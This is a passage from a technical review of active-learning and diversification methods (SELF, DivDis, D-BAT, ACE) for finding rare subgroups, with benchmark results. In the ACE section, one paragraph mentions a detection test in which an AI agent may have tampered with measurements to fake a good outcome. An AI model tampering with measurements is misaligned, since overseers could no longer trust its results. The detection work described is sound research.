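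The assumption that $\alpha + \beta$ stays fixed matters most. LaBonte and colleagues justify it by noting that early stopping barely changes average accuracy. But doubling every weight in the last layer would double $\alpha + \beta$ without changing any predicted class, and so without changing accuracy. Suppose the early copy had half the final model's weights in the table, 0.15 and 0.35. The scores would then differ by 0.65 for the waterbird on water and by only 0.05 for the one on land, which reverses the result. Training can increase the size of the weights, so an early copy may differ from the final model partly in this way.

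Dropout does not keep the sum fixed either, because it removes units at random. If the resulting changes in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the scores would differ by the same amount on average in both groups. Minority examples could still rank higher, because real classifiers convert scores to probabilities with a curve that is steepest near 50%. The probability is often near 50% when the bird and the background suggest different classes. Selection by dropout disagreement would then work much like selection by uncertainty.

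The theorem measures disagreement by the difference between the two models' probabilities (the total variation distance), while SELF uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence gives more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, it is four to eight times as high for probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11 as for 0.45 and 0.55, depending on which model comes first in the formula. When LaBonte and colleagues selected examples with the theorem's measure instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.9% to 72.9% on CelebA and from 70.7% to 66.3% on MultiNLI. It changed by less than one percentage point on the other two datasets.

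### Results on four datasets

The figures below are averages over three runs. Class-balanced training and retraining sample each class equally often. The researchers used their own version of DFR.

| Method | Labels from the held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ordinary training | All class labels | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
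| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | All class labels | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random selection | Up to 500 class labels | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | Up to 500 class labels | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | All class and group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Early-stop disagreement comes close to DFR on three of the four datasets and is within about three points of it on CelebA. It averages 81.7% across all four, compared with 83.0% for DFR and 69.9% for class-balanced ordinary training. This is a strong result for a method that uses no group labels for selection or finetuning.

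When the queried examples are chosen at random, SELF averages 79.2% and keeps about four fifths of its gain over class-balanced ordinary training. Choosing them by disagreement instead adds 1.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.7 on CelebA and 5.7 on MultiNLI, but loses 1.4 on CivilComments. The standard deviation of the disagreement results is 0.9 points on CelebA and 2.5 on MultiNLI, so these two datasets provide some evidence that the choice of examples matters, although the results come from only three runs.

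On CelebA, random selection also beats retraining on the whole held-out set by 6.5 points, although both draw from the same mix of groups. The advantage must come from the rest of the procedure, such as finetuning the existing layer on a small batch. It may also come from tuning, because LaBonte and colleagues used group-labelled validation data to choose SELF's batch size and learning rate but used fixed settings for last-layer retraining.

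The Waterbirds result provides little evidence about finding rare images, because the images that are rare in the training set are common in the pool. The validation set splits each class evenly between land and water, so half of the pool is waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. When LaBonte and colleagues instead held out part of the skewed training set, class-balanced last-layer retraining reached 77.4%, compared with 92.6% when it used the validation images. They do not report results for SELF with a pool held out from the training set.

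Compared with ordinary training, early-stop disagreement lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points on CelebA and 4.3 points on CivilComments. It raised the average by 3.8 points on Waterbirds and changed it by less than a point on MultiNLI.

### Misclassified examples as an alternative

A simpler way to look for minority examples is to collect those that an ordinary model gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* (2021), the best-known method of this type, trains a model briefly, then trains a second model that gives more weight to the training examples the first one misclassified. This requires no group labels for the training data, but it needs class labels to identify the errors, so it cannot be used to choose which unlabelled examples to label.

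Two variants of SELF select the held-out examples with the highest loss, one under the final model and the other under an early-stopped model. The next table gives the share of worst-group examples that each variant selected and its worst-group accuracy.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stop disagreement | 67% → 93% | 2% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 4% → 71% |
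| Dropout disagreement | 55% → 92% | 13% → 86% | 13% → 70% | 3% → 69% |
| Misclassification | 45% → 93% | 25% → 83% | 51% → 63% | 4% → 72% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 45% → 92% | 7% → 80% | 37% → 66% | 20% → 73% |
| Share in the pool | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Share if all groups were equal | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

Here, "worst group" refers to both minority groups on Waterbirds and both groups with 0.7% to 1.0% of the training data on MultiNLI. These pairs come from experiments with a wider search over settings than those that included random selection. Only the accuracies for early-stop disagreement are the same in both sets of experiments.

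The largest difference is on CivilComments, where early-stop disagreement scores 13 to 16 points higher than the misclassification variants. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to how accuracy changes during training. Methods such as Just Train Twice rely on the early model doing badly on the worst group and improving later. On CivilComments, accuracy on toxic comments that mention an identity falls as training continues, so the early model's mistakes are a poor guide to that group. Disagreement still works because it only requires the models to differ greatly, in either direction.

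The shares in the table don't fit this explanation well. Worst-group comments made up 37% of the comments selected by early-stop misclassification, which is five times their share of the pool and higher than their share under early-stop disagreement. With misclassification by the final model, they made up 51%. Both variants found plenty of toxic comments that mention an identity, but the model learned little from them.

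After finetuning on high-loss comments from CivilComments, the model classified only 0.4% of those same comments correctly. The corresponding accuracy was 58.1% for comments selected by early-stop disagreement and 91.1% for comments selected at random. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the last layer cannot fit the misclassified comments unless the features change. The 0.4% accuracy could also be due to the choice of setting, if the one that did best on the validation data hardly changed the model. Under either explanation, the labels of the high-loss comments were of little use to the last layer.

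High-loss examples also include those with wrong labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) reimplemented misclassification SELF in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. With clean labels, its worst-group accuracy was 92.8% on Waterbirds, 83.5% on CelebA and 60.6% on CivilComments, close to the original figures. After they flipped 10% of the retraining labels at random, it fell to 60.5% on CelebA and 7.6% on Waterbirds. About 60 of the 600 Waterbirds images would then have the wrong label. The model confidently predicts the true class for many of these images, which conflicts with the flipped label, so they have the highest losses and enter the retraining set first. The 7.6% accuracy is far below 50%, which suggests that the last layer learned to reverse its predictions.

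Disagreement avoids this problem at the selection stage because the learner ranks examples before receiving their labels. If 10% of annotators' answers were random errors, about 10% of the labels in the batch would be wrong, rather than most of them. Stromberg and colleagues tested only misclassification, so we don't know how well disagreement SELF tolerates such a batch. They attribute the weak result on CivilComments to the rarity of toxic comments combined with class balancing. This cannot fully explain the result, because early-stop disagreement also balances the classes and reaches 79.1%.

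Misclassification did slightly better on MultiNLI, where the early-stopped variant reached 73.3%. Published figures for Just Train Twice on this dataset vary too much to settle the comparison. LaBonte and colleagues cite 67.5%, while *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites 72.6%.

### Whether better group balance explains the gain

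Early-stop disagreement raised the worst group's share of the retraining set on all four datasets. If SELF worked by making this set more balanced, larger increases in the share should bring larger increases in accuracy, but they did not. On CivilComments, the share rose from 7% to 24%, almost the level for equal groups, yet random selection was still slightly more accurate. On CelebA, the share rose only from 1% to 2%, or from about five blond men to ten in a batch of 500 portraits, yet accuracy was 3.7 points higher than with random selection.

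The other variants show the same mismatch on CelebA. Blond men made up a balanced 25% of the examples selected by misclassification, which reached 83%, but only 13% of those selected by dropout disagreement, which reached 86%. LaBonte and colleagues still regard group balance as the main factor, but they suggest that some examples within a group are more useful than others. They think disagreement selects uncertain examples, whereas misclassification selects the most difficult or noisiest ones.

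*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, December 2025) examined why retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. Two of the four researchers had also developed SELF. They first suspected *neural collapse*, in which long training moves the features of all examples in a class towards a single point. If so, majority examples would dominate that point and bias the last layer, and held-out examples could correct the bias because their features had not collapsed. They found no strong evidence of collapse, even after training for more than three times the usual length.

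They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains over ordinary training only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. The accuracies of retrained and ordinary models were closely correlated on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with average coefficients above 0.9. On CelebA the average was 0.74, and for one held-out ratio it was only 0.35. Group balance therefore explains the least on CelebA, where SELF improved accuracy with almost no change in balance.

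These findings also change how to interpret the earlier results for class-balanced retraining. Hill and colleagues attribute much of its apparent advantage to a weak baseline on CelebA and CivilComments, where drawing repeatedly from the smaller class harms ordinary training, and to the balanced validation set on Waterbirds. They count SELF's disagreement rule among the techniques that improve group balance, but they did not test SELF. They also allow that the specific examples may matter, since in a few cases retraining beat every ordinary model by more than a standard deviation.

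Qiao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that examples from the same group differ in value. Their method learns a separate weight for each held-out example by estimating how a small increase in that weight would affect the loss on a group-labelled target set. In the best models, total weight differed between groups, and individual weights varied widely within each group. When the researchers flipped some class labels on Waterbirds, the method gave almost all the mislabelled minority images weights close to zero. It reached 78.5% on MultiNLI by retraining only the last layer, compared with 74.7% for DFR in their experiments and the 70.7% published for SELF. This suggests that the features did not limit SELF's performance there.

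None of this shows that disagreement finds the most valuable examples within a group. A direct test would compare the examples SELF selects with a random set containing the same number from each group. If SELF still did better on CelebA, the difference would have to come from which portraits it selected within each group.

### Group labels for choosing the settings

SELF uses no group labels to select examples or finetune, but its published results depend on them to choose settings. The researchers used half of the validation set as the pool and the other half, with group labels, to find the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. For early-stop disagreement, they had 27 combinations of three batch sizes, three learning rates and three saved copies. The same search has only nine combinations for random selection, which needs no second model. Disagreement therefore has more chances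 to find a setting that does well by luck.

The search also needs more class labels than the final batch contains. Each saved copy ranks the pool differently, so trying all three with 500 queries each could require up to 1,500 labels or, on Waterbirds, labels for the entire pool. Someone who had to pay for each label would need to choose the batch size and the copy in advance, and the reported accuracies do not measure how well the method would work under that restriction.

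SELF can use far fewer group labels than in the main experiments. When LaBonte and colleagues cut the group-labelled validation data to 1% of its original size, SELF kept more of its accuracy than DFR did with its retraining data cut to 1%. The reduced validation set had six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA, where 99 random images include about one blond man. Accuracy on a single image is either 0% or 100%, so worst-group accuracy is little help in choosing SELF's settings. SELF's good results in this test therefore suggest that many settings work about equally well.

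Even a few group labels require someone to know which groups matter, as with AL-STD. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) criticises many methods in this field for assuming this knowledge in the validation set and ignoring groups that nobody has identified beforehand. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) infer groups during training without group labels, but still use group-labelled validation data to fit the last layer and to choose among saved networks. They compare the networks after refitting the last layer, pointing out that one with low worst-group accuracy beforehand can then become the best. The same could apply to SELF, which takes its features from the end of ordinary training and uses the earlier copies only to select examples.

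## Training models to disagree, then labelling where they do

AL-STD and SELF both get their second model by making a small change to ordinary training, such as new weights or an earlier stopping point. If the shortcut fits all the labelled data, both models may still rely on it. Other researchers therefore add disagreement to the training objective. They train two models to fit the labelled data while making different predictions on unlabelled data, then request a few labels to see which model is right. This requires minority examples in the unlabelled data, but not in the labelled data.

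### Why an ordinary ensemble may not help

An ensemble of networks that differ only in random choices, such as their starting weights, would be the simplest source of disagreement, but simplicity bias can lead all of them to the same shortcut. They then make the same mistakes on minority images, and a learner that requests labels where the networks disagree would not select those images.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested an ensemble of two networks on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were completely correlated, which they made by removing both minority groups from the labelled data. The ensemble's worst-group accuracy was 34.8%. Using labels from the test distribution to pick the better network raised it only to 36.0%, so neither network had learned a good rule. In a small artificial task with three inputs, independently trained networks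 all used a roughly equal mix of the three, so random starting weights produced little variety there either.

### Two heads on one network

Their own method, *DivDis*, trains a single network with several *heads*, usually two. Each head is a final layer that makes its own prediction, and all the heads share the layers before it. The labelled examples come from the source distribution and the unlabelled ones from the target. Training minimises

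$$\sum_i L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

Here $L(f_i)$ is the ordinary loss of head $i$ on the labelled data, and $\hat y_i$ is its prediction for a target example. The mutual information between two heads is

$$I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

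DivDis lowers the mutual information between two heads' predictions across the unlabelled data. Mutual information is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. BALD uses the same measure to score single inputs.

The last term penalises a head if the share of target examples it assigns to each class is far from an expected share $p(y)$, which usually comes from the labelled data. Without this term, a head could be independent of the others by giving every target example the same class, which would make it useless. Each training step processes one labelled and one unlabelled batch, so it takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary step.

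Lee and colleagues explain the method with photographs of cows and camels. In the labelled photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show both animals equally often on both backgrounds, and one head has learned to classify by background. There are three simple possibilities for the other head:

| Rule of the other head | Agreement on unlabelled photographs | Mutual information |
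|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | 1 bit |
| Opposite of the background rule | 0% | 1 bit |
| Animal | 50% | 0 bits |

A head that always gives the opposite answer disagrees as much as possible, but it still uses only the background. This is why DivDis trains heads to be independent. Of the three rules, only the animal rule uses a new feature, and it also fits the labelled photographs. The opposite rule could fit them only if the network reversed its answers on unlabelled photographs alone.

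After training, the heads disagree about cows on sand and camels on grass. For a cow on sand, the background head might give "cow" a probability of 0.05 and the animal head 0.95. If the annotator labels this photograph "cow", the animal head is right, and the learner keeps that head.

### Labels that choose between heads

With real data, the heads are less clear-cut, so DivDis requests several labels:

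1. Give each target example the score $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, the total distance between the heads' predictions.
2. Query the labels of the $m$ examples with the highest scores. Most of the experiments use 16.
3. Measure each head's accuracy on these examples and keep the most accurate head.

DivDis uses these labels only to choose between heads it has already trained, whereas SELF uses its queried labels to update the last layer. Because DivDis changes no weights, the network cannot memorise the new labels, and a handful can be enough. But if neither head has learned to recognise the animal, more labels will not help.

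With two classes and two heads, exactly one head is right about each example where they predict different classes. If the better head is right on 80% of these examples, choosing a head using one label selects the better one 80% of the time, and choosing by a majority of three labels selects it 90% of the time. "Better" here means more accurate on the queried examples. The work on multiple groups showed that the head with the higher accuracy on these examples does not always have the best worst-group accuracy.

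Lee and colleagues also tried labelling random target examples, which an annotator can do before training starts. They prove that

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to choose the best of $N$ heads with probability $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads and 95% confidence, this gives 36 labels if their error rates differ by 50 points and 877 if they differ by 10.

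On the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues, querying by disagreement found the better head with one label, while random querying needed about 32. The digit was independent of the vehicle in the unlabelled images, so the two rules gave different labels for about half of them. Random querying would be at a greater disadvantage if the rules differed on only 5% of the pool.

A person can sometimes choose between heads without any target labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that affect a prediction. On a labelled image, both heads gave the same answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the right head from that image.

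### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the labelled part of several datasets and used the original validation sets as unlabelled target data. They used four versions of CelebA, each with a different pair of attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset (class; shortcut) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
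| Waterbirds (bird; background) | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI (relation between sentences; negation) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA (open mouth; lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA (attractive; smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA (wavy hair; high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA (heavy makeup; big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

DivDis has the highest accuracy in five of the six rows, often by a wide margin. The exception is wavy hair, where it does worse than ordinary training. Group DRO was unlikely to do well in this comparison, because it can only give more weight to groups that appear in the labelled data.

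A further test on Waterbirds and CelebA compared DivDis with two alternatives, using between 4 and 128 target labels. One alternative added minority examples to the training set and trained in the ordinary way, and the other was DFR. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both with 128. Even with randomly chosen labels, it needed far fewer than they did, so much of the advantage comes from having two different heads to choose from.

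DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because it also trained on the unlabelled target images, about 1,200 of them for Waterbirds, which the alternatives did not use. The Waterbirds validation set also suits DivDis unusually well because it is evenly split, which makes the bird and background rules independent, as the DivDis objective requires. The alternatives had the advantage of receiving examples that the researchers had selected by group, and finding these in practice would take extra annotation.

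### Medical images

The chest X-ray experiment used a naturally occurring shortcut. Many patients with a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, already have a chest drain when they are X-rayed. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, but the patients who most need a diagnosis do not yet have a drain. Lee and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it.

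For patients without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis, a small improvement but larger than the variation between runs. A standard method that trains on a model's own predictions for unlabelled data reached 0.721. For patients with a drain, the AUC hardly changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. To get the improvement, the researchers chose a set of unlabelled X-rays, half of which showed a drain, so someone had to know about the shortcut and annotate it.

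Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, used to test tumour detection. DivDis trained on 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital absent from the labelled data. Its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. A change of hospital goes beyond subpopulation shift, so this result is less direct evidence about rare groups.

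### D-BAT and opposite predictions

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time, called diversity-by-disagreement training (D-BAT). It trains an ordinary model first, and then a separate second model that minimises

$$L(h_2) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over unlabelled examples, and $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class $y$. If both models give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.7. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. D-BAT therefore favours opposite predictions on each unlabelled example, whereas DivDis favours predictions that are independent over the whole set.

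The argument for D-BAT starts from the version space $V$ of models that fit the labelled data. If the correct rule $g$ is in $V$, then

$$R_{\text{target}}(h_1, g) \le \max_{h_2 \in V} R_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_2)$$

The first model's target error is at most its largest possible disagreement with another model that fits the labelled data. D-BAT trains the second model to approximate that maximum. The bound behind AL-STD uses a similar quantity, but defined over every pair of candidate models, including those that fit the labelled data badly.

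The two models share no layers. Pagliardini and colleagues train them one after the other, because joint training was unstable and tended to lose the simplest rule, which might be the correct one. They then keep the model with higher validation accuracy or average the predictions of both, rather than querying labels to choose between them.

Compared with ordinary training, D-BAT raised test accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on a version of Coloured MNIST in which each digit always had its own colour. On the images of digits and vehicles, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed animals and other objects in place of cars and trucks. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and to 88.8% with images from a different one.

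Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how the method can fail. If the network can easily tell labelled images from unlabelled ones, it can keep using the background to classify the labelled images and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. The models then disagree without learning anything new. Large networks can do this more easily, which is one reason the best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 down to one millionth across their experiments.

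### Each method suits a different pool

The two groups of researchers disagreed about the right objective. Pagliardini and colleagues described a task in which the two rules give opposite predictions on every unlabelled example. The mutual information between the first rule and the correct second rule is then at its maximum, so minimising it leads to a wrong rule halfway between the two.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that which objective works best depends on the share of unlabelled examples for which the shortcut gives the right answer. In a simple task with two inputs, they proved that D-BAT finds the correct rule when this share is zero, and that a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence finds it when the share is one half.

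Experiments with digits and vehicles confirmed the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled data did not suit the method. Changing the weight on disagreement did not make up for the loss. The effect was smaller on a completely correlated version of CelebA:

| Share of unlabelled portraits on which the shortcut is right | D-BAT | DivDis (trained in sequence) |
|---|---|---|
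| 0% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

This is a serious limitation for active learning, because the pool often has the same imbalance as the seed set. If the pool had equally common classes and the 95% correlation between bird and background found in the Waterbirds training set, the bird and background rules would share 0.71 bits of mutual information. DivDis would then penalise the pair of heads it is meant to find, one following each rule. Two independent heads would have to disagree on half of the pool, so even if they disagreed on every minority image, 90% of the images they disagreed on would come from the majority.

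Benoit and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on the starting network. On the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, they always kept the better of DivDis's two heads, and its worst-group accuracy still varied widely:

| Network, with pretraining on ImageNet photographs | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelled photographs | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
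| Vision transformer, labelled photographs | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, reconstruction of hidden patches | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The vision transformers are a newer type of image network than ResNet-50. The one that learned by reconstructing hidden patches had the highest accuracy on ImageNet, so a network that does well on ImageNet is not necessarily a good starting point here. DivDis's best score is 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. The later experiments used a different build of the dataset and turned off the random image changes that DivDis normally applies during training. Either change could explain some of the difference.

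Which network works better also depends on the unlabelled data. In a task built from small photographs, Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabelled data. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet-18. With the other set, the figures were 55.4% and 77.0%. The two networks initially learned different shortcuts, and D-BAT did well only when the unlabelled data contradicted the shortcut its first model had learned.

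Training more models did not solve these problems. Going from two models to five brought no meaningful improvement, and DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few. Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for $n$ unlabelled examples, a set of $2n-1$ models can exist in which no two agree on more than half of the examples and none is more accurate than chance. Training many models to disagree is therefore not enough, and the network must also already tend to learn useful features.

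### Disagreement on selected examples

A pool with few minority examples calls for models that disagree on those examples and agree on the rest. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, designed a method for this. It also uses two heads on one network, but the user sets a minimum share of the unlabelled data on which the heads should differ. Training then repeats three steps:

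1. Fit both heads to a batch of labelled examples.
2. In a batch of unlabelled examples, find those on which the heads are already most likely to give opposite answers, up to the minimum share.
3. Train the heads to give those opposite answers more confidently, and put no pressure on their predictions for the other unlabelled examples.

The minimum share starts at zero and rises during training. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss whenever the two rules differ on at least the minimum share of examples in each direction. For DivDis, this holds only when the rules differ on one specific share of examples, which is half if the classes are balanced. For D-BAT, it holds only when they differ on every example.

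The researchers compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, varying the share of conflicting examples in the unlabelled data from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% was the most accurate method when the true share was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it was the most accurate at shares of 50% and above, but did poorly below that. They used test labels to match heads to rules, so these results measure what the heads learned and exclude the risk of choosing the wrong head.

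The user therefore has to know roughly how common the conflicting examples are. A minimum of 10% would be too high for a pool like the Waterbirds training set, where conflicting examples make up 5%. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimums and taking the highest one that does not noticeably raise the validation loss. This gave a strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on real images, but they knew the right answers when they chose the threshold for "noticeably". They also warn that the heads can learn to disagree about features unrelated to the task.

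In one test of ACE, a language model must tell whether a good outcome is real or an AI agent has tampered with the measurements. The pool is naturally skewed, with tampering in about 10% of the unlabelled cases. ACE detected tampering better than DivDis on both datasets, but a specialised method that uses the separate measurements did best.

Training models to disagree on supplied samples also takes a lot of computation, according to Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining by adding small adjustable layers to a finished network and searching for settings that change its predictions while keeping its accuracy. They tested this on handwritten digits, X-rays for pneumonia and small photographs. None of these is a standard benchmark for rare groups,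 so it is unclear whether the disagreements fall on minority examples.

### When the correlation is only partial

Most of these tests use complete correlation, but real training data usually contain a few minority examples. Both heads must then fit those examples too, which makes it harder for one of them to represent the shortcut. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that DivDis will not produce different heads if only one rule can achieve a low training loss. Daniels and colleagues tested this on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, with the following results and standard deviations:

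| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% ± 2.9 | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% ± 19.4 | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0% ± 3.2 | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, minimum share 10% | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE, minimum share 50% | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

D-BAT did worse than ordinary training, while DivDis still helped. The criticism that these methods fail under partial correlation therefore applies here to D-BAT but not to DivDis. Tuning may explain part of D-BAT's poor result. Daniels and colleagues kept the settings from their experiments with complete correlation, where the disagreement weight for Waterbirds was 0.15. Pagliardini and colleagues used 0.0001 on the ordinary dataset and reported that average accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7%.

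Lee and colleagues had earlier compared DivDis with Just Train Twice on the ordinary datasets. The result depended on whether they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, or by average accuracy:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, settings chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, by average | CelebA, by worst group | CelebA, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
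| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Tuning DivDis without group labels hurt it little on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA, which is a practical advantage over SELF. When group labels were available, however, it was 26 points behind Just Train Twice on CelebA, probably because most women in the full dataset are not blond. A head that classified by gender would misclassify all the non-blond women, so the loss on the labelled data discourages the split between heads that DivDis needs.

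## Uncertainty of a single model and random choice as rivals

All the methods so far need a second model, which takes extra training and helps only if the two models differ in the right way. A single model gives a probability for each class, so a learner could instead query the examples that model is least sure about. Choosing at random needs no model. A second model is worth training only if selecting by disagreement yields better examples than these simpler rules.

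### Three ways to measure uncertainty

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for class $y$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be its two most probable classes. The usual scores are

$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - p(y_1 \mid x), \qquad \text{margin} = p(y_1 \mid x) - p(y_2 \mid x), \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

The learner queries the examples with the highest least-confidence score, the lowest margin or the highest entropy. With two classes, all three scores depend only on the larger predicted class probability, $p$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, least confidence and entropy fall and the margin, $2p-1$, rises. All three rules therefore rank the pool by how close $p$ is to 0.5, so the learner queries the same examples whichever it uses.

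With three or more classes they can differ:

| Probabilities of three species | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.48 |

The margin rule would query the first photograph, while the other two would query the second. Most benchmarks for rare groups have only two classes, so results on them are comparable even if one paper uses "margin" and another "confidence".

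### Uncertainty without disagreement

By the formula for BALD, the entropy of the average prediction of $M$ models has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

The first part is high when each model is unsure, even if they all agree. Suppose three models give these probabilities of "waterbird" for two photographs:

| Probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the models | Disagreement |
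|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.40, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.760 | 0.446 | 0.314 |

A learner that uses entropy would query the first photograph, and one that uses disagreement would query the second. If the bird in the first photograph is blurred, the photograph's label may be of little use. But if the photograph shows a waterbird on land, and all three models detect both the bird and the forest, the learner that uses disagreement would miss a valuable example.

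A single biased model can be unsure about minority images for the same reason. Suppose the background adds 2 to the log-odds of the class it suggests, and the bird adds an amount $c$ to the log-odds of its own class. The model's confidence in its prediction is then:

| Effect of the bird ($c$) | Bird and background match | Bird and background conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 82% |
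| 1.5 | 97% | 62% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

If the model ignores the bird, it is equally confident about both kinds of image, so its uncertainty doesn't help find the minority. Once it has learned something about the bird, it is less confident about the conflicting images, even though the background still determines the prediction up to $c = 2$. Single-model uncertainty can therefore help find the minority even when the model is biased, but only if the model has partly learned the core feature.

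### Pretrained models and rare examples

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether pretraining provides this partial knowledge. For images, they finetuned a ResNet-50 from BiT, a family of models pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs. For text, they used the language model RoBERTa-Large. They compared a learner that queried the examples it was least confident about, a few at a time, with one that queried at random.

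There was no validation set to decide when to stop training, so training stopped once the training loss fell to 0.1% of its starting value. In a small check on Waterbirds, this worked about as well as stopping by validation accuracy. In the same check, querying uncertain examples gave much higher average accuracy than querying random ones when labels were few (85.6% versus 69.9% after 32 seed labels and 64 queries).

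The main experiments had these results:

| Dataset | Task | Seed labels | Queries | Gain in average accuracy over random choice | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 40 | 320 | 11 points | 5 times |
| Treeperson | Whether a photograph contains a person | 40 | 320 | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| iWildCam | Animal species in camera-trap photographs | 182 | 1,456 | 9 points | 1.8 times |
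| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | 10 | 90 | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The last column compares how many labels each learner needed to reach the final accuracy of random choice. On Waterbirds, the gain was about 25 points on images where bird and background conflict. These images make up half of the validation set, so they account for essentially all of the improvement. The learner queried both minority groups, not just the rarer class (waterbirds), far more often than their share of the pool would predict.

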